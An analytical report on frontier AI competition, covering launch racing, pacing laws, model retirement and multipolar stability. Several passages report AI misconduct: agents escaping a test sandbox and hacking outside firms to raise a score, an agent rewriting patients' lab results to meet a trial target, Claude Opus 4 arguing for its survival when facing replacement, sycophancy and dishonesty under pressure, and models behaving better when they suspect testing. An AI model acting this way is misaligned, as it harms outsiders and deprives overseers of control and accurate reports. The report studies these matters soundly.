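Customer loyalty therefore helps a company keep its existing customers if it delays a launch, but it also makes winning new customers first more valuable. If 11 per cent of customers left every year indefinitely, the average customer would stay for nine years. If half left every year, the average would be two, and each customer won at a launch would be worth less than a quarter as much. Loyalty probably makes companies race harder while most business is new, and should make them race less hard once growth slows.

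Investors did not treat a delay as costly on the one occasion when there was a quick share price reaction to judge by. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model, and its shares jumped (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They were up about 8 per cent in early trading (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). This is weak evidence, because the shares had been volatile since their listing eleven days earlier and Anthropic announced several other things that day, including a plan for legislation that would bind its rivals.

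Some direct evidence supports the third claim, that companies cut testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days for safety checks that had once taken months, and people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient. Both explanations may be true, and the number of days doesn't establish whether the tests got worse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind drove unsafe development in an idealised race with human participants. If that applies to companies, fast turnover is a problem because it regularly causes each of them to fall behind.

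Some customers care about safety. In Menlo's 2024 survey, safety and security together were the most common reason for changing models. Fortune (2026) observed that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to turn this into a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator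 Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

A deeper limit is that buyers mostly pay for their own safety. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data, and it may leave a supplier whose agents break into other companies' systems. It has much less reason to pay extra to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, including its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lists this shared hazard as a separate cause of racing, alongside the contest itself and firms' preference for earlier profits.

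### What the companies have done

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous abilities. Under the revised framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In theory, this clause could deter rivals from dropping safeguards, because they would gain less if OpenAI followed, but it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

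Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The change came during its dispute with the Pentagon, although an unnamed source said the timing was unrelated, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Menlo estimated that Anthropic already had the largest share of business API spending, so a strong commercial position was evidently not enough to make the company keep a promise that did not bind its competitors.

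Many employees of AI companies would prefer limits that apply to every company. On 28 July 2026, workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the letter and offered to help develop the tools, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to explain that each company would prefer that all slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

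Yet both companies paused without a binding agreement. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

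These pauses count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that companies will slow down before something goes wrong, because both followed incidents. The two companies also paused within weeks of each other, so neither fell far behind. OpenAI's pause did it little visible harm, since it was gaining business customers in August and tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' index in September. Any effect on sales would have come later, because customers notice a late release rather than an interrupted training run.

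Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. How long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

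By then Amodei had publicly asked for a slowdown. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to control it, and that commercial incentives made the risks more acute. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The White House's accord with the companies later that month was voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

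### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November Amodei proposed a law that would make a company wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. The law would not on its own stop the company from selling the model, and existing customers would lose nothing at first. It would have to cover every frontier company, because otherwise rivals could buy access to the new model and use it in their own research while its maker waited.

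Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security work. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and it is, compared with a typical lead. The gap between the 14 days Anthropic accepts alone and the 60 to 90 it wants for everybody is only a rough indication of how much competition holds it back, because Anthropic describes its own steps as experiments.

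A delay that looks large to competitors can have little effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. He supports the wait but wants a longer one.

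### Whether pacing rules would protect the leaders

In August 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He said the company spreads fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source competitors. He compared a regulator to the DMV, the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such constraint. Axios reported in December that he also called the November plan regulatory capture.

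Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn answered Sacks with the example of restaurants. San Francisco regulates them heavily and still has more than 3,000, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

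Restaurants are a poor comparison because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model, but this difference supports Amodei's side of the argument. If a training run costs $1 billion and the required tests cost $50 million, the tests add 5 per cent to a cost that already keeps nearly everybody out. Such rules would have little effect on a startup that is ten months behind and exempt. They would apply to it only as it approached the frontier, and by then it would need billions of dollars anyway.

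Amodei's position on liability also doesn't fit well with regulatory capture. A company seeking capture would normally want compliance with the rules to protect it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says compliance should not give companies that protection, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

The companies could still profit from a slower pace. If the average lead grew from seven weeks to 14, each leading model would have twice as long to earn a premium before a rival matched it. The leading companies would also spend less on racing each other, while customers would wait longer for better models. This would happen even if every executive were sincere, so it is a better reason for suspicion than Amodei's motives. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to delay their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms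 of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the pace. He and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's influence, but Sacks sees the regulator as the problem, while an independent regulator would partly meet Karpf's objection.

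Much of this dispute depends on unsettled details. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made. Amodei's wait, for instance, would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than those of any existing model, the rule holds back only the leading company and helps the others catch up. If it means above a fixed level, the rule also holds back every company that reaches that level later, when the first may already have finished waiting.

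## Whether retiring older models removes safer ones

Frequent releases also shorten how long existing models stay in use. If older models are safer than their successors, and companies retire them once most users have moved on, fast turnover repeatedly removes safer systems. Companies do retire models fairly soon after users leave, but the claim that older models are safer is much harder to support, partly because "safer" can mean several things.

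### What happens when a company retires a model

A company can remove a model from its app and still sell it to developers. OpenAI took GPT-5.1 out of ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027. Once the company shuts down API access too, requests for the model stop working and customers can no longer use their fine-tuned versions. The company may still keep the weights and could then bring the model back, but unless it does, nobody outside the company can use it.

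Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so users who prefer an old version of Google's Gemma can keep it, and so can anyone who wants a version with weak safeguards.

When Google retires a closed model, it sometimes redirects requests for that model to another one. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. A customer's program may therefore keep running on a model the customer never tested. Anthropic's API instead returns an error for requests to retired models, which stops the program but alerts its owner.

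The companies also give different amounts of warning. OpenAI sets minimum notice periods, as does Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The Google figures below come from dates in Google's release notes.

| | Notice before shutdown | Time from release to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months; o3: 20 months; GPT-4o (August 2024 version): 29 months |
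| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 12 months; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14 months; Claude 3 Opus: 22 months |
| Google | In recent cases, from no notice to about 15 weeks | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks; Gemini 4 Argon: 9 weeks; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 months |

Anthropic also usually promises to keep a new model available for at least a year. The five Claude models from 2025 that it has retired were available for between 12 and 14 months. Google's promises have been less firm. On 18 September 2026 it wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. About six weeks later it announced that it would retire 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

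### Why companies retire models

The main reason companies give for retiring older models is a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number it serves. To answer quickly, a model has to stay loaded in the memory of its own chips, and it needs a minimum number of chips however few people use it.

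Suppose one server handles 1,000 users, and a company runs at least 20 servers for every model so that a fault doesn't take the model offline. A model with a million users needs 1,000 servers, or one per 1,000 users. A model with 2,000 users still needs 20, or one per 100 users, so each user costs ten times as much to serve.

In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI also told developers that it retires models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose between them. Safety and liability concerns can lead a company to shut down a model sooner, because continuing to sell it after learning of a serious fault makes any later lawsuit harder to defend.

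Losing users leads to a model's retirement because the remaining users become expensive to serve. But most users have left by the time the model is shut down. If 99 per cent of a safe model's users have already moved to a riskier one, the shutdown affects only the last 1 per cent. Any harm comes mostly from the quality of the successor.

### Three meanings of "safer"

An older model may be less able to do harm, it may behave better, or people may understand it better after long use. It can have any one of these advantages without the others.

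Older models are usually less able to do harm. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could use it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic also passes Claude Fable 5's flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, a practice that relies on the older model being less able to do harm.

Keeping an old model available doesn't stop an attacker from choosing a new one, so releasing a more capable model adds the same danger whether or not the company retires the old one. Retirement is a loss for customers who want a limited model, such as one that can sort letters but couldn't break into other software. A small current model can often do that job instead.

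**Long use** gives an older model a more lasting advantage, which is easy to quantify. If *n* independent uses of a model have produced no serious failure, then with 95 per cent confidence

failure rate < 3 ÷ n

A hospital that has run a model on 300,000 letters without a serious error can put the serious error rate below 1 in 100,000. If it tests the successor on 1,000 letters and finds no serious errors, it can only put the rate below 3 in 1,000. The successor may well be better, but the hospital has 300 times less evidence about it. Both estimates assume that staff would have noticed the errors and that future letters will resemble past ones.

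When a model is replaced, even by a better one, some of what the customer learned from using it no longer applies. A company can cause the same loss without retiring anything, by changing a model but keeping its name. Long use also sometimes shows that a model is dangerous, which is a reason to withdraw it.

### The same safety test on several generations

Several groups have each run a single test on models of different ages, and in the broadest comparison newer models tended to behave better. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a robot that looks after patients. The correlation between release date and how often a model broke the rules was −0.61, where −1 would mean that each newer model always broke the rules less often than the one before. The trend also held among closed models alone (−0.40)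 and open-weight models alone (−0.46).

Two narrower studies also found improvements in newer models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) followed seven model families and found that the newest models in every family wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest. Security did not always improve as fast as ability, though, so a newer model may write much more working code with a similar fraction of it unsafe. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, in Google's models. The Pro models' average score fell from 1.94 in the 2.5 generation to 1.46 in the next, with lower scores indicating less sycophancy.

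Safety can improve over several generations of a model and still get worse in one of them. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find prompts that would make each of four Gemma models give harmful answers. About 21 per cent of the resulting prompts worked on Gemma 1, 19 per cent on Gemma 2, 34 per cent on Gemma 3 and 12 per cent on Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and treats the pattern as suggestive, but every run on Gemma 3 gave a worse result than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Someone who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 therefore probably got a less robust model. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also found uneven changes from version to version within model families.

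In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave two generations of models from four companies the same 726 provocative prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the newer models from Mistral and Alibaba did so less often than their predecessors. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests, which explains part of the rise. A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing every request, even though it would be useless, so some of the change may result from making the models more helpful. The three researchers work at Appen, which sells data for training and testing AI.

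Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, so nobody can now repeat that comparison through its API. Mitra, by contrast, could still run a 2024 open-weight Gemma model on a single chip in 2026. Retiring closed models makes it harder to find out whether their removal does harm.

#### Agents under pressure to meet a target

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison for agents in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, to which they have since added models from 2026. They gave each agent 40 tasks in which it could meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting errors.

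Each job came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only mentioned it. A panel of AI models judged whether the agent had broken the rules on purpose. The table shows how often the panel found that it had.

| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
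| Kimi K2 (0905) and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would produce. The GPT result is the best evidence that turnover can remove a better-behaved model, since OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and will shut it down in the API on 1 April 2027. But OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Sol as the replacement, whereas Li, Fung and colleagues tested GPT-5.5. The scenarios are also artificial, and no human checked the AI judges' scores.

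Violation rates differ much more between companies than between model generations. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor barely changed the rate, while replacing it with either Gemini model would have raised it to over 40 per cent. For a customer worried about this kind of behaviour, the choice of company therefore matters more than the model's age.

The two Gemini models show that behaviour can also improve quickly. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro. The judges also scored the seriousness of each agent's misconduct from 0 to 5, and the average fell from 2.35 for the older model to 1.82 for the newer one, more than chance would explain. Keeping the older model in use would have been riskier, and Google shut it down in March. Newer models more often suspect they are being tested, which weakens such comparisons because a model may behave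 better when it suspects a test.

A newer model can also be worse in one respect. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic. It more readily followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-known model that a company has retired against its users' wishes, and it was also the one that plaintiffs singled out as dangerous in lawsuits. OpenAI released it in May 2024. An April 2025 update made it so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

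On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work, and about 6 per cent did both. Users who depended on it for work had learned its quirks and built their routines around it, while others had named it and mourned it as a friend.

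Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public campaign. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include demands for rights or a say in the decision (27.7 against 14.9 per cent). One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 51.6 per cent included such demands, but there were only 31 of these posts. Mentioning a loss of choice had no clear connection with expressing grief.

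The result suggests that people objected to how OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. It doesn't establish cause, because Lai identified both the complaint and the demand from words in the same post, and someone who writes "forced" is likely to write about rights anyway. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to use a protest hashtag, so the 27 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many GPT-4o users were attached to the model.

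In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The plaintiffs acted for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a summary of an Associated Press report on the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. If true, the allegations would be a serious example of the pressure to release early, but a court would have to decide whether the model contributed to the deaths.

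On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creativity its supporters had missed. Business customers could use it in their custom assistants until 3 April. Users kept their old conversations, but newer models now continue them.

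The 0.1 per cent figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among the people who could choose it. Most ChatGPT users have free accounts, and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent could also be several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits in its announcement, though they gave it an obvious reason to withdraw the model. It continued to sell dated versions of GPT-4o through the API for another 11 months, so it evidently considered the model safe enough for some uses. But it removed the version tuned for chat from the API four days after withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. That fits a concern about companionship more than one about business software, but low use would also explain it.

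Nobody has published a study of whether users were better off after GPT-4o was withdrawn. The withdrawal may have protected some people from a companion that agreed with whatever they believed. It may also have hurt people who relied on the model, since some of the posts Lai quotes credit GPT-4o with easing anxiety or depression. Strong demand for an old model is poor evidence that it is safe, because users may value the trait that makes it harmful.

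The same demand also affects the successor. OpenAI used the feedback to make its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone. If it went too far, sycophancy could return in these models. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawsuits against the company continued in October 2026, when eight states sued and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in one week. These suits are poor evidence about its current models, because a complaint can concern conversations from long before it was filed.

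### What Anthropic preserves

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of any it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement about its development and use, and records any preferences about future models. When Anthropic tried this with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a guide for those users.

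One reason for these steps is that retirement can itself create a safety risk. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, particularly by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved badly when the test left it no ethical options. Anthropic is training future models to respond better, and hopes that a gentler retirement process will also make such behavior less likely. Its most speculative reason, by its own account, is that models might have experiences that matter morally.

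Anthropic did not promise to give anyone access to a retired model or to act on a model's preferences. Its promise to preserve the weights lasts only as long as the company does and doesn't include a copy held by anyone else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the promises better than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wanted a practical way for people to keep using old models.

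Claude 3 Opus is a partial exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it chose this model because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. It had also been Anthropic's most aligned model when it came out in March 2024. The company has not committed to doing the same for other models, though it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

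Preserving a retired model's weights can help researchers or courts that later need to examine it, and makes it possible to revive the model if it turns out to have been safer. But preservation alone doesn't restore service to users who relied on the model, such as a hospital whose system stopped working on the shutdown date.

### How to lose less when a model retires

Companies could let customers keep older models for longer. Microsoft supports generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud for at least 12 months, then gives existing customers another six. OpenAI lets some large organisations switch on older models in ChatGPT for a limited time, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Longer support gives customers time to test a replacement, but it uses chips that could serve many more people, and it would also have kept GPT-4o in use for longer. It makes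 most sense when the customers who need the old model pay for it, as with OpenAI's dedicated capacity.

A hospital, bank or court needs to know exactly which version of a model it is using, because any approval or testing applies only to that version. OpenAI and Anthropic sell dated versions for this purpose, but automatic rerouting of the kind Google uses can send requests to a different version. Contracts for regulated uses should guarantee a minimum period of availability and require an error message rather than a silent switch to another version. They would still need an exception for newly discovered dangers, since a fixed version also keeps its faults.

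Access for researchers is cheaper to provide because they can tolerate slow answers and occasional downtime. A company could load an old model onto a few servers only when somebody needs it. The arrangement for Claude 3 Opus is a working example. Extending it to other retired models would let outsiders repeat old safety tests, though it wouldn't help ordinary users.

Before shutting down a model, companies could also compare its safety with that of the recommended replacement. OpenAI now advises customers to compare outputs, response time and cost, but doesn't mention safety. The company already tests its new models, so the extra expense would mostly come from running the same tests on the old one while it is still available.

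Such a comparison needs a large sample and new attacks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in serious failures from 1 to 2 per cent, a company needs about 2,300 test runs on each model. Li, Fung and colleagues used 80. Reusing prompts that worked on the old model would also miss many of the new model's weaknesses. Fewer than 7 per cent of the prompts that Mitra found against other Gemma models worked on Gemma 3, compared with 34 per cent of those from a new search. If the replacement is worse, the company can fix it or postpone the shutdown, but keeping the old model available is difficult once its chips are running something else.

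## Whether several leading developers make a stable balance

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take turns in first place so often that none of them looks able to dominate. A situation is called "multipolar" when several developers or states have AI of comparable power. Such a balance is stable if nobody can force the others to obey, and nobody has a strong reason to try or to take a desperate risk to avoid losing. The frequent changes of leader are good evidence about the recent market, but the pattern may not continue if progress becomes much faster.

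### Number, gap and rotation

People who discuss multipolarity often don't distinguish between how many developers are near the frontier, how far ahead the best one is, and how often the leader changes. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, as three imaginary AI industries show.

| | Developers near the frontier | Lead of the best one | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent leader | 5 | one month | none |
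| Rotation | 3 | two months | several a year |
| Near-equals | 20 | two weeks | almost weekly |

Customers in the industry with a permanent leader have four alternatives that are only a month behind, while customers in the industry where the lead rotates have two that are two months behind. The industry with a permanent leader is still the most closed when judged by time in first place.

The industries also differ in how easily they could slow down. A developer can stop for about as long as its lead without being overtaken, so the permanent leader could pause for three weeks on its own. For a three-month pause, everyone near the frontier would have to agree. If each developer had to check on each of the others, there would be three pairs in the rotating industry, ten in the one with a permanent leader and 190 among the near-equals. The industry of near-equals would therefore be the hardest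 to slow down, although it looks healthiest by most market measures.

The real frontier looks most like the rotating industry, although a rival usually needs three or four months to match a leading model.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If two developers are on the same path and one is ahead, then

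ratio of their task lengths = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 64 |

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At the current pace, a developer six months behind would reach eight and a half hours. If the doubling time were one month, the same developer would reach only 25 minutes.

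These ratios apply to a narrow kind of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, so they are closer to a new employee's times than to an experienced one's. The measure describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

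Equal ratios between time horizons also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time looks fairly robust. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation ErnestScribbler (2026) tried in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, although a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. That error matters less here because the table depends only on the doubling time.

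A more serious doubt is whether gains on tidy tasks carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Models also do worse where the work needs judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A developer whose models handle tasks 64 times as long therefore doesn't have 64 times the power. Its power also depends on how many copies it has the chips to run and on what it can do with the results.

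### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether the leading project gains one depends largely on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, a project three months behind won't have started it when the leader finishes. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

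A large technical lead isn't automatically decisive. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did, but never came close to dictating Soviet policy. It had few bombs at first and was unwilling to use them for that purpose. Advanced AI might shorten the time between invention and usable power, but somebody would still have to build the factories and weapons.

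Market turnover so far is a weak guide to Bostrom's question because it shows rivals catching up only at today's pace of research. If research became 3.6 times as fast for everyone, time horizons would double every month. If every part of catching up sped up equally, a three-month lead would shrink to about 25 days, but the leader's task length would still be 1.8 times its rival's, so the balance between them would stay the same.

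But some parts of catching up may not speed up. Suppose that two of the three months are research and the third is a training run that takes as long as before. The lead then shrinks only to about seven weeks, and the ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.9. The leader would change more often even as the gap in ability grew.

The gap grows much faster if only the leader speeds up. If two developers start level, and one doubles its time horizon every month while the other still takes 3.6 months, the faster developer's time horizon will be about 20 times as long as the other's after six months.

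METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

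Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that it will compound. He breaks the process into three steps: better models do more research work, more research work raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first step now looks much stronger than he had thought. He still sees a likely obstacle in the second, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and at some point extra researchers (human or AI) may be waiting for chips. He thinks the doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of this objection but not versions in which the shortage comes later.

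Outsiders can't judge how large Anthropic's private lead is. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable commercial precaution, but it also suggests that Anthropic thinks it knows useful things its rivals don't. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier developers are always about level.

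### Why several leaders might keep one another in check

The case for stability starts from the claim that no developer is far enough ahead to overpower the others combined. This is well supported for released models, since a three-month lead at today's pace is far from a decisive advantage.

The argument also depends on rivals noticing a dangerous move in time and being able to stop it, and both are more doubtful. A company can keep its best model private, and a rival that found out would have few lawful ways to respond beyond competing harder, publishing what it knew or going to a government. Governments would have to do most of the checking, so what they can see matters more than how many companies there are.

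Customers offer a different kind of protection, since a company can't dictate terms to customers who can leave. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the clearest example, but it also shows a drawback. The Pentagon could leave because other companies had models good enough to replace Claude, and for the same reason, Anthropic's limits on military use bound only Anthropic. A monopoly supplier could have imposed good limits as well as bad ones, but when there are several suppliers, a determined customer can usually find one that will agree to its terms.

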